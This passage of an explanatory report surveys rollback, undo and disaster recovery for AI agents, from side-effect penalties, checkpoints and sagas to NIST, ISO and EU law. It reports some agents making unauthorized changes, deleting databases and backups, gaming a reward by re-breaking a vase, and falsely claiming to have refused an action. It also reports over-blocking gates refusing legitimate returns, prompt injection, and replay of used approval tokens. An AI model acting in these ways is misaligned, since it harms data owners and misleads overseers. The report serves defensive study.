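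The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(a; b) measures how well the agent can get from state a to state b. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can. Suppose a room holds three vases, each either whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. With all three whole, every state is reachable. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one reachable state and gives a penalty of 0.875.

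The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. With the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would irreversibly change the state the agent was meant to preserve. The whole-file restore that erased a colleague's edit had the same flaw of treating other people's legitimate changes as damage.

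A better baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, which is roughly the goal of a three-way merge. With this baseline, though, an agent whose job was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues removed this behaviour by comparing the world at each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

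The exact calculation requires computing how reachable each state is from every other, which is feasible only in tiny grid worlds. A production database has far too many possible states. The formula also counts all states equally unless someone adds weights, even though a state in which the customer records survive matters more than most.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) taught an agent to undo its own work. The agent learns two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One does the task, and the other, the reset policy, returns everything to its starting state. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how likely it is to get back to that state afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

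The method reduced how often a person would have had to step in and reset the environment. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the robot eventually did as well as one trained in the standard way, with half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many. But the reset policy learns from experience, and early in training it can miss a dangerous state. That does no lasting harm in a simulation, but it could cause permanent loss if the agent is working on a shop's only database. Krakovna and colleagues add that because methods of this kind protect the starting state, they also encourage the agent to interfere with other people's changes.

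Side effects are still common in agents built on language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, often while completing the task correctly. Penalizing side effects can also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested agents that do favours for one another. In cases designed as traps, a penalty for harming an absent team cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

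### Searching for an undo before acting

POLAR (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program that checks an agent's tool calls, does a similar job to the reset policy but uses handwritten rules instead of learned ones. It looks for an inverse sequence, a series of further calls that would undo the proposed call. If it can't find a good enough sequence, it blocks the call.

Before POLAR can score an action, someone has to write rules describing how each tool relates to the others. An exact inverse, or an action that can reverse itself under a stated condition, gets a score of up to 1, equal to the rule writer's confidence in that rule. A compensating action gets that confidence multiplied by one minus the expected loss, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.81. An action that permanently uses up a resource or sends something outside the system scores zero. A sequence gets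 the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

Exact inverses are rare, as can be seen in the rules for airline bookings. Cancelling a flight and booking it again produces a new reservation number, so this counts as compensation rather than an exact inverse. Emailing a travel certificate scores zero. Handing a customer over to human staff also scores zero, because it sends something outside the system. A gate that blocks these handovers could make an agent less safe, since asking a person for help is often the right thing to do.

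Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains came from weaker models on airline tasks, where Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.35 to 0.46. In retail, POLAR often made results worse. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 there, and POLAR had stopped it from processing returns 150 times. Customers may legitimately ask for returns, and irreversibility is a poor reason to refuse an action the customer wants.

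It isn't clear that the search for inverses caused the gains, because blocking most changes may have been enough. Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it improved Qwen3-8B's score by about as much as the full version did. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm. POLAR never tests the inverse sequence by running it, so it establishes only that someone wrote down an undo. Waghmare and Sufi's Git test suggests that this is weak evidence that the undo works.

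### What the agent believes and what has happened

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider a user who changes their mind while an agent is working. They divide the agent's situation into an epistemic state, which is the instructions, results and reasoning in its context, and a world state, which is what it has changed outside the context. Software can always roll back the epistemic state by truncating the context, but it can roll back the world state only as far as the agent's past actions allow.

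One scheme sorts actions into four classes that resemble R0, R1, R2 and R4: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It has no counterpart to R3, the class for data that only a support desk can restore. The idempotent class is meant for actions that change nothing, but its formal definition includes any action that has the same effect when performed twice as when performed once. Deleting a table meets that definition, so a deployer who relied on it alone could classify a deletion as harmless.

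Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model cannot remove the cost of undoing a compensable action it has already taken, or make an irreversible action reversible. This follows from how they define the classes, but it means that deployers who want more recoverable agents have to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation command or moving the irreversible steps to the end of the job.

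They also tested a method for deciding how far back to go. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that nobody can reverse exactly, undoes the work from that point on, and keeps everything before it. On simulated tasks such as planning an event, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid what it could and started again. The method discarded less than one completed action per run on average, while starting again discarded more than 11. An agent that knew the final instructions from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for having acted too early.

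Confusing the two kinds of state can mislead the owner. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents abstain when they should, found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Restarting an agent from an earlier point in its conversation doesn't undo its actions either. If the agent no longer has a record of sending a payment, it may send it again.

### Disclosure

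No backup can reverse a disclosure, because a disclosure changes what people know. An operator can remove a secret from an agent's context by truncating it, but nobody can remove the secret from the memory of a customer or competitor who has read it.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's fixed rule, a deployer may lower the class of many actions by arranging for a saved copy, but not the class of a disclosure. The rule applies when the purpose of an action is to deliver content to outsiders. If a notification is only a by-product, as when moving a meeting automatically alerts the guests, the class depends on whether someone can undo the underlying change. This boundary is hard to apply consistently, and a reviewer who counts every notification as a disclosure will assign higher classes.

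Actions that look like reading can also disclose data. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but the address an agent requests can contain data, which then reaches whoever runs the website. So once an agent has read any data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats every later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The session rule was tested by replaying recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some of these runs, attackers had planted instructions in material the agent read. In 29 runs, a successful attack could be traced to a particular action. The session rule would have paused that action in all 29, while a simple rule of asking before any change would have paused it in 18. The session rule would have caught the other 11 only because it treats web requests as possible leaks.

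The rule would have interrupted people only slightly more often, with 1,904 requests for approval over 1,209 ordinary runs, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. But Waghmare and Sufi had expected it to reduce interruptions. The replay also can't show how people would have responded to the requests, and someone who approves requests out of habit may approve the leak.

### Four hard cases

The classifications disagree most about sent emails. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical software, treats a mistaken notification the same way. However, Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi's rule on disclosure classifies it as R4. Each view is reasonable for some emails. A correction is enough for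 a wrong delivery date, but it is useless if the email contained another customer's medical details. An agent's permission to send email usually covers both kinds, so R4 is the safer default unless the deployer can restrict the recipients and the content.

**A deleted public post.** If the agent published the post by mistake, deleting it prevents new people from reading it but doesn't affect people who have already read it or any copies they made. The post was a disclosure, so it stays R4 even after deletion. If the agent deleted a post that the company wanted to keep, the company can republish the text from a saved copy, but the replies and the links to the original may be gone, so this is compensation at best. Without a saved copy, the text may be lost for good.

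A bank transfer between two accounts with the same owner is easy to reverse, apart from any fees. When the money goes to someone else, Zhai and colleagues and *Task-State Governance* both treat a settled payment as irreversible. That is too strict in some cases, because an honest recipient may send the money back. Such a payment fits R3, since the payer needs the recipient's cooperation. If the recipient has spent the money and disappeared, the payment was in effect R4. The payer cannot know which class applies when the agent makes the payment.

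An administrator can usually reverse a **changed access right** with one command, but Waghmare and Sufi generally put changes to access in R3. If the agent opened a private folder to the public, closing it restores the setting, but anyone who copied the files in the meantime still has them, which makes the change a disclosure. If the agent locked out a colleague, an administrator can restore access within minutes. But if it removed the only administrator, nobody left inside the company has the authority to reverse the change, and the owner has to ask the platform for help.

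## How well do rollback tools for AI agents work?

An agent may take fifty steps before anyone notices a mistake, some on a laptop and others in a bank's or airline's systems. A rollback tool has to deal with the whole series, so it needs more than an undo command for each action. Developers have borrowed three main designs from older software. Checkpoint and restore saves the agent's state at intervals and can return to any saved point. A saga pairs each step with another that offsets it. Staging keeps changes from taking effect until someone commits them.

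### One trip under three designs

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of a user who wants to fly from San Francisco to Berlin, go on to Cologne and fly home, for at most $5,000. The trip takes five bookings: the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight back. Suppose an agent makes the first three, emails the user's arrival time to a friend in Berlin, and then finds that Cologne has no rooms on the right nights. The user decides to travel on different dates.

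Under checkpoint and restore, the software copies the agent's context and its environment before each step. The environment is often just the files in the agent's working folder. When the Cologne booking fails, the software restores the copies from before the first booking. The itinerary file is blank again, and the agent can plan for new dates. But the airline, the Berlin hotel and the railway keep their own records, which the checkpoint does not contain. The user still has three paid bookings and the friend still has the email, but the agent's restored context has no record of them.

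A saga changes the outside companies' records too. Each step T has a compensating step C, such as cancelling the train after booking it. If step 4 fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, cancelling the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. It works backwards because later steps can depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. Chang and Geng's system stores the booking numbers and cancellation terms the agent needs for this outside its context, since models tend to lose track of details in long conversations. After the cancellations, the agents replan only the affected part of the trip.

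Cancelling a booking does not always bring the money back. In Chang and Geng's example, the flight is cancelled "with applicable fees", and on a non-refundable ticket the user may lose the whole price. The compensating step for the email is a second email, which is little help if the friend has already taken the day off work. The rule also compensates only the steps before the one that failed, but a booking can go through and still look like a failure if the confirmation is lost. The user would then pay for a hotel room that the saga never cancels.

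miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes staging for nearly everything an agent does. The agent never contacts the airline or the email service directly. A layer of software in between lets it look things up freely, saves its emails as drafts and puts its other changes in a queue. Purchases wait for explicit approval. If the Cologne hotel is full, the user discards the whole batch and has nothing to undo. Staging is the only one of the three designs under which the friend never gets the wrong email. Programmers already work this way when they let a coding agent write on a separate branch of a project and review the result before merging it.

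An airline does not hold a seat while a batch waits for review. The last room in Cologne may also be taken during that hour, so that the booking fails after the user has committed the first three actions. Staging can't help at that point, and the user needs a saga. miclchen also warns that an agent may treat a draft email as sent and send a follow-up that refers to it. miclchen roughly estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions might take two to five minutes, but nobody has tested this.

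### Finishing more tasks

Most published measurements concern checkpoints. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which ideas were wrong. The tool then restores the old context and files and adds the note to the context.

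The researchers tested the rewind tool on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering assignments, each with between five and twelve hidden requirements. After every submission, the test program shows the agent the first requirement it has not met. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, an agent that continued from its current state finished 62.2% of the assignments, and an agent with the rewind tool finished 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, the gain was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. An agent that restarted from scratch with notes from earlier attempts reached only 70.8% on that benchmark.

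Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the tool at a time:

| Version of the agent | MettleBench assignments finished |
|---|---|
| Full rewind: files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Context not rewound | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| No note from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not rewound | 43.9% |

The last row matters most for recovery because it shows that partial rollback can be worse than none. An agent that returned to an earlier point in its context without restoring its files did far worse than an agent that never rewound, presumably because it was wrong about what was in its folder.

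In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) added a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions. The reviewer checks on the agent every few steps, or when the agent asks for help, and decides whether to roll back. If so, the tool looks for the latest checkpoint without the problem, to keep as much finished work as possible. The tool's notes leave out claims about the present. For example, they can record where the agent found a key before the rollback, but not that the agent is holding the key.

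The tests covered simulated household chores, simulated science experiments and GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. The method's average score across the three was 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, depending on the model. The largest gain came with DeepSeek-V3, which rose from 62.86% with no recovery method to 69.43%. On GAIA, the strongest of the three models did slightly better with a method that only has the model reflect on its mistakes and restores nothing.

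Rollback alone did not reliably help. In Yu and colleagues' science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, rollback without notes scored 69.37%, notes without rollback scored 70.48%, and both together scored 76.75%. GA-Rollback, an earlier tool, did worse with DeepSeek-V3 than no recovery method, averaging 47.72% against 62.86%. It rolled back about three times per science task, and the new method about once.

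### Evidence of repaired damage

An agent that gets out of dead ends can finish more tasks without repairing anything that belongs to someone else. In a further test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had become stuck and let copies of the agent continue with and without the rewind tool. Of the copies with the tool, 30% finished, compared with 8% of those without it. They call this a recovery rate, but it measures finished assignments. In all these tests, a program also alerted the agent that something was wrong, and the owner of a damaged database may not have such a program.

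One of the developers' cases does show the rewind tool undoing an agent's own mistake. The agent, running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, had to fix a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent was supposed to leave them unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six. Without the rewind tool, the agent made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch recovered the originals every time but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed 26 times. The rewind tool restored the state from just before the cataloguing, which recovered the originals and kept the repairs. This is a single case that the developers chose, and nobody else was using the folder.

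*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) studied repair more directly. A developer writes rules in plain language, each with a trigger, a check and a remedy. One rule, triggered whenever the agent runs Python code, checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent deletes the copy and looks for others. After a repair, the agent stops its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

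The researchers report success rates above 90% for detection, repair and prevention, using GPT-5 as the model. For coding agents, the repair rate covers only 122 of the 567 incidents the tests produced, from seven of the 25 categories. All 122 repairs succeeded. The researchers treated the other 18 categories as irreversible and left them out. Those include posting sensitive files online and deleting sensitive files, accidents in which an owner most needs a means of recovery. The other excluded categories are mostly faulty code, which a programmer could presumably rewrite.

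Simulated household robots also repaired the damage in 134 of 143 incidents, and agents that use a web browser did so in 43 of 47. The coding agent's remedies took about ten seconds on average. Xiao and colleagues had no rival system to compare with, and they wrote the rules from the same lists of risks that they tested, so the results are little evidence of how well the system would handle unforeseen accidents. When they had a model write the rules instead, some of its remedies were impossible, such as "restore deleted file". The design also relies on the agent that caused the damage to notice and repair it, which Vanlightly advised against.

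STRATUS deals with damage to live systems, though mostly damage that was there before the agent arrived. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects the fault, one diagnoses it, one tries to fix it, and one undoes the fix if it makes matters worse. To decide whether it did, the system calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

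The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each problem counts. Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the severity score is no higher afterwards, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them one by one, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

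Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting level after any such attempt, assuming the system can exactly reverse every attempt that raises it. Attempts that lower severity or leave it unchanged stay in place. To make the assumption hold, the system rejects any action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions and that perfect undo is difficult where a change involves outside services.

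The score also leaves out lost data. If the rules failed to block a command that deleted old customer records, and the deletion set off no alert, the severity would not rise and the system would keep the change. The proof covers only the state before and after each attempt, so customers could have been suffering from the outage while the severity stood at 30.

STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of simulated cloud faults. Chen and colleagues credit much of this to the undo, which lets the agent reverse a risky repair and try another. The result counts only faults fixed, so it doesn't show how often the undo restored everything exactly. Some companies already use other repair agents on live systems, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, notes that every report of this use comes from the operator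 that built the agent, with no independent replication.

SagaLLM's tests are the furthest from real damage. Chang and Geng used four planning puzzles. In one, a family has to get to a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner after a flight arrives three hours late. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, working alone, moved dinner to 6:30 and sent the host out with the turkey in the oven, although someone had to stay home for fire safety. SagaLLM prevents such mistakes by storing each person's position and constraints outside the conversation, then returning everyone to the last saved state before replanning. Compensation in these puzzles means cancelling schedule entries, which involves no fees and can't be refused, so the puzzles do not test the part of a saga most likely to fail on a real trip.

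### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Restoring a checkpoint can cause new damage. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns garbled data, and the agent crashes. The software automatically restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment. It sends another $500, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

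Banks guard against accidental repeat payments by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. This works for ordinary programs that send an identical request when they retry. A language model writes a new request with a new number when it retries, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running a different company's model. All ten restored agents paid twice, while none of the ten agents that ran without a restore did. Ten trials in one set-up can't show how common the problem is, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything unusual about the test.

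Rewinding an agent can restore a used approval in the same way. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the unused token and tells it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it refused the second deletion every time.

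AgentRewind avoids part of the problem. It reads the results of steps before the chosen checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so it does not repeat a payment made before that point. A payment made after the checkpoint is in the part of the run that the tool discards. The agent's note might mention that payment, but the design does not guarantee it.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate log of every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with that log. If the request had the same purpose as an old one, the system would return the old reply without moving any money. If the request differed, such as by naming another recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly approved a new line of work. They have not built this, and the second model could make mistakes. It may be simpler to have ordinary software assign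 the reference number before the checkpoint, so that a restored agent cannot invent a new one.

In the trip to Berlin, the same fault would leave the user with two flights, because the agent would plan from an empty itinerary and the airline would have no reason to refuse a second booking.

### Undo in coding agents

The coding agents Cursor and Claude Code let users return to an earlier checkpoint, as do LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, two toolkits for building agents. According to Zheng and colleagues, Google's documentation warns that rewinding cannot undo effects on outside systems. The same limit applies to any checkpoint that covers only the agent's side. Such a checkpoint cannot reverse changes to a database on another company's server, sent emails, payments or changes to a cloud account.

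It is harder to tell whether shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system, can be undone, because one command can do almost anything. A tool that records the whole working folder, as AgentRewind does, can restore a file that a command deleted there. A tool that records only the changes made in its own editor would miss that deletion. Neither tool could reverse a command that deleted a table on a remote server. The undo button may look the same in all three cases, so users need to know what it covers before relying on it.

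Replit's checkpoints could include Lemkin's database because Replit was also the platform. Cursor, by contrast, had no access to Railway's backups of PocketOS's data.

Undo can also revert too much. A Cursor user reported that going back to one agent's checkpoint reverted other agents' work. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent products and toolkits and found complaints about repeated actions in most of them, including emails that CrewAI sent twice and repeated charges from n8n. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. A LangGraph developer confirmed the problem there and said the software's design makes it hard to fix. Most of the evidence is user reports from 2025 and early 2026, so the companies may have fixed some of these faults since.

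### How rare rollback is in research

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next, and recorded which of ten stages of handling that information each work dealt with. Retrieval came up in 269 works, writing in 200, auditing in 88 and forgetting in 66. Rollback came up least often, in 27 works, or about 6%. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after data had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

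Some of the 27 works can reverse a change to the agent's own memory, some can compensate for a half-finished series of steps, and some can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues call the last kind "rarer still" but do not count it separately, so 27 is an upper limit on the number of works with the ability that PocketOS or the traveller to Berlin would need.

Ding and colleagues made extra searches for work on rollback and related topics, so a careless search does not explain the low count. But their subject is agents' memory, and many papers on memory involve no outside effects to reverse. They describe their figures as estimates for the works they collected, not a census of the field. The count also covers research rather than products, so it would miss a company such as Railway that adds a waiting period to its delete command. Interest is growing. None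 of the collected works from before 2025 dealt with rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026.

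## What do disaster recovery standards require, and do AI safety rules ask for it?

Rollback is rare in research on AI agents, but companies had been restoring lost databases for decades before agents had access to their systems. Standards bodies have written down much of what those companies learned, and the EU has made some of it law for banks. Knowing what these standards and laws require makes it easier to judge how far AI safety rules neglect recovery.

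### What the standards ask for

NIST wrote its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) when tape backups were common, but most of its advice still applies. The guide is for US federal agencies, though NIST notes that private companies may use it too.

Planning starts with a business impact analysis. Staff identify the jobs that depend on a system, work out how long the organisation could manage without each one, and decide what to restore first. The longest outage the organisation will accept for a job is that job's maximum tolerable downtime. The system's recovery time objective (RTO) normally has to be shorter, because people still have to catch up on missed work after the system comes back.

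NIST wants a written policy on how often to make backups and what they should cover. NIST also calls it good practice to keep copies at another site, far enough away that the same disaster is unlikely to hit both. Staff should regularly check that they can retrieve files from the copies without errors, and should practise restoring the system on different equipment. Each recovery team needs a leader and a deputy, and a senior official needs the authority to start the plan and decide how much to spend. Training should happen at least once a year and prepare people to work without the written plan, which may be unavailable in the first few hours of a disaster.

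Much of this is advice. In the guide's first version, NIST said that agencies had to run a full practical test of their more important systems every year. It soon deleted those sentences, with the comment "This is not a requirement". A separate NIST catalogue of security controls still requires agencies to test their plans, but they choose how often. In the guide, NIST also prefers prevention to recovery wherever prevention is feasible and affordable.

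ISO's *Security and resilience — Business continuity management systems — Requirements* (2019), better known as ISO 22301, is a standard that organisations can be certified against. It covers roles and authorities, impact analysis, incident response, recovery and a programme of exercises. ISMS.online, which sells help with certification, tells its customers that they need regular tests based on realistic scenarios. A certificate is stronger evidence that a company manages business continuity properly than that it could restore a particular database by the next morning.

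ISO/IEC 27031 deals more closely with computer systems. According to ISO (2025), it gives guidance on restoring services within agreed times, including services that depend on a cloud provider. The final draft, ISO's *Cybersecurity — Information and communication technology readiness for business continuity* (2024), has separate headings for suppliers and for contracts covering outside dependencies. Both matter to any company that keeps its backups with its platform. Besides the RTO and RPO, IEC (2025) names a minimum business continuity objective, which is the lowest level of service an organisation can accept during a disruption. PocketOS was probably close to that level when it ran on a three-month-old copy.

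NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from 2024, is voluntary and describes results rather than methods. Recover is one of its six main functions, alongside Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect and Respond. Organisations that follow the framework create, protect and test backups. They check a backup before restoring from it, and check the restored system before declaring it back to normal. They decide for themselves how many hours recovery may take.

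The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) turns similar advice into law. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, with lighter duties for the smallest. Article 11 requires firms to conduct an impact analysis and, at least once a year, to test their continuity plans with scenarios that include cyberattacks and a switch to backup facilities. Article 12 requires them to set an RTO and an RPO for each function and to test their restoration procedures periodically. A firm that restores backups with its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source. It must also check the recovered data, for example by reconciling it with other records.

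### A worked example

Suppose the online shop takes 400 orders a day and backs up its database at 02:00. An agent deletes the database at 17:00. The newest copy is 15 hours old, so if orders arrive evenly through the day, the shop has lost

400 × 15/24 = 250 orders.

The real number is probably somewhat lower, since these 15 hours include most of the quiet night and leave out the busy evening.

The database takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000,000 megabytes, and the shop can copy it back at 200 megabytes per second:

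2,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes.

This is only the copying time. Before copying starts, someone has to notice the deletion, find the right copy and get permission to use it. Afterwards, someone has to check the result.

The shop also needs time to catch up, as NIST points out. The managers decide that it must be fully up to date again by midnight, which gives a maximum tolerable downtime of seven hours. Staff can reconstruct the missing orders from payment records at about two minutes each. One person would need 8 hours 20 minutes for all 250 and would miss the deadline even if the database came back instantly. Three people would need 2 hours 47 minutes, which happens to be the same time as the copying takes. That leaves an RTO of 4 hours 13 minutes for the database. After copying, less than an hour and a half of that remains for noticing, deciding and checking.

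Backing up every hour would help more than a faster connection. The shop would then lose at most about 17 orders, which one person could re-enter in 34 minutes, but hourly copies cost more to make and store. NIST describes the choice with two curves, one showing that an outage costs more the longer it lasts and the other that a recovery system costs more the faster it has to work. The sensible recovery time objective (RTO) is where the curves cross, and that point differs for every organisation.

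An auditor could check these figures for errors. The shop could also restore the copy on a quiet Sunday and time it. If the job took six hours instead of 2 hours 47 minutes, the managers would know before an accident that their plan fails. None of the rollback tools for agents includes this kind of calculation for the owner's data.

### What an AI agent changes

NIST advises keeping backups far away because a fire or a broken disk destroys what is near it. An AI agent can delete any backup its credentials allow, however distant, but a nearby backup may be safe if the agent lacks permission to delete it. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups because deleting the volume deleted them too.

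Expensive protection can fail for the same reason. For the most important systems, NIST suggests mirroring, in which a second system holds the same data as the first at all times. This works well if a building burns down, but when an agent issues a valid deletion command, the mirror normally carries it out too. That leaves both of the shop's databases empty, so it still needs older copies.

Agents can also delete backups before anyone can step in. The agent in the PocketOS case took nine seconds, whereas a person who deletes backups one at a time may have second thoughts, or a colleague may notice. Containment can still limit later damage, but the recovery path has to survive everything the agent can do before a person reacts.

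Slow damage is harder to deal with than fast damage. If the shop's agent started tidying postal addresses on 1 March and dropped the flat number from 50 of them a day, about 1,000 would be wrong by 21 March, when somebody works out why parcels are coming back. The shop keeps 14 nightly copies, so the oldest would date from 8 March and already contain a week of damage. Every copy would restore without errors, but none would have all the correct addresses.

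The shop would have appeared to meet an RPO of 24 hours on each of those days, because nobody knows which copies are usable until someone finds the fault. Keeping copies for 30 days would have preserved a clean one from the early hours of 1 March. But restoring the whole database from that copy would throw away 20 days of business, or 8,000 orders. It would be better to take only the old addresses from it and compare them with the current ones, taking care not to overwrite the addresses of customers who really have moved. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem of keeping later work when they tested undo on a single file.

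Much of the protection against ransomware should also work against damage by AI agents. Ransomware attackers look for the backups first, often using stolen but valid credentials, and may spend weeks inside a network before anyone notices. An agent can cause similar damage by mistake, using credentials the company gave it.

### Isolated recovery accounts

*Cyber recovery on AWS*, a guide by Panwar and two colleagues at Amazon's cloud business, describes cyber recovery as restoring a system "when you cannot trust your own recovery inputs". The guide addresses attackers, but the same design would also limit a mistaken agent.

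The AWS design uses three accounts. The shop's website and database run in the production account, where the agent works. A recovery account is used only to control the backups. The third account is an isolated recovery environment, where staff restore and inspect a backup. It has no network path to production or the public internet, so anything harmful in the restored copy cannot spread to either.

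The recovery account holds the backups in a locked vault. Until the retention period ends, nobody, not even the account's most powerful administrator, can delete a copy or shorten the period. AWS can also require several named people to approve a restoration. If the shop's agent had full control of the production account, it could delete the live database but not the copies in the vault.

A locked copy may still contain bad data. AWS distinguishes a successful restoration, which shows that the backup was readable, from validation, which shows that it is safe to use. A malware scan would not detect the shop's damaged addresses, so the shop would need checks specific to its business, such as an alert if the number of addresses without a flat number jumps. Copies of different services may also come from slightly different times, so one could include an order while another lacks its payment.

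To choose a backup, staff first use logs to work out when the damage began. They then test the newest backup from before that time, and if it fails, they test the next older one. AWS advises keeping backups for longer than the organisation realistically takes to notice a problem. The shop that kept 14 days of backups didn't follow this advice because nobody had asked how long a wrong address might go unnoticed.

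Restoration can go faster if several people work at once. In AWS's plan, some staff investigate and test copies of the data while others rebuild the servers from saved instructions. Nobody loads the data until the approvers have accepted a copy. The team also replaces every password and access key that may have been exposed. An agent's deployer should do the same, because the agent may have written a key into a log or file.

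AWS rebuilds the servers from code, and acknowledges that this works only if the damage did not reach the code. That assumption fits coding agents badly, because their job is to change code. If an agent can also rewrite the instructions that build the shop's servers, those instructions need a protected copy too.

AWS sells the parts of this design and gives no figures on how often restorations that use it succeed. All three accounts normally belong to one organisation, so the design may protect an owner less if they lose control of the whole organisation. A small company may find three accounts and a panel of approvers excessive. It could get much of the benefit from one separate account where production can send copies but can't delete anything.

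### Recovery in European law

The EU AI Act mentions recovery measures but does not require them. Article 15 says that high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and that developers "may" achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article also concerns the resilience of the AI system itself, so a hiring system that kept working through a power cut could meet this requirement even if it had damaged the employer's records.

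Article 14 comes closer to requiring recovery. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, and to override or reverse its output. A recommendation to reject a job applicant is easy to reverse, but reversing a command that has emptied a database depends on backups, and Article 14 sets no RTO, RPO or restoration test.

These duties would not apply to most of the accidents described so far, because the Act limits the high-risk category to particular uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. An agent that tidies a shop's database is unlikely to qualify. The duties for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

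The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is for model developers. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to keep assessing and reducing severe risks after releasing a model. They also promise to report serious incidents and what they have done to correct the problem, but they do not promise to restore anyone's data. In this kind of law, "corrective action" mostly means repairing or withdrawing the product.

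Older laws are more demanding. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to be able to restore access to personal data in good time after an incident, where the risk makes that appropriate. It also calls for regular tests of their security measures. The shop's customer table contains names and addresses, so the duty to restore access applies to a European shop whether an agent, an employee or a flood destroyed the table. The NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to have measures for backup management and disaster recovery. DORA's requirements also apply to a bank whose database was deleted by an agent.

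Several of the strongest recovery duties in European law are in laws that hardly mention AI, so anyone who searches only the AI Act will wrongly conclude that European law neglects recovery. These duties mostly fall on the deployer and give the vendor little reason to make its agent's actions easier to undo.

### Guidance from governments and expert groups

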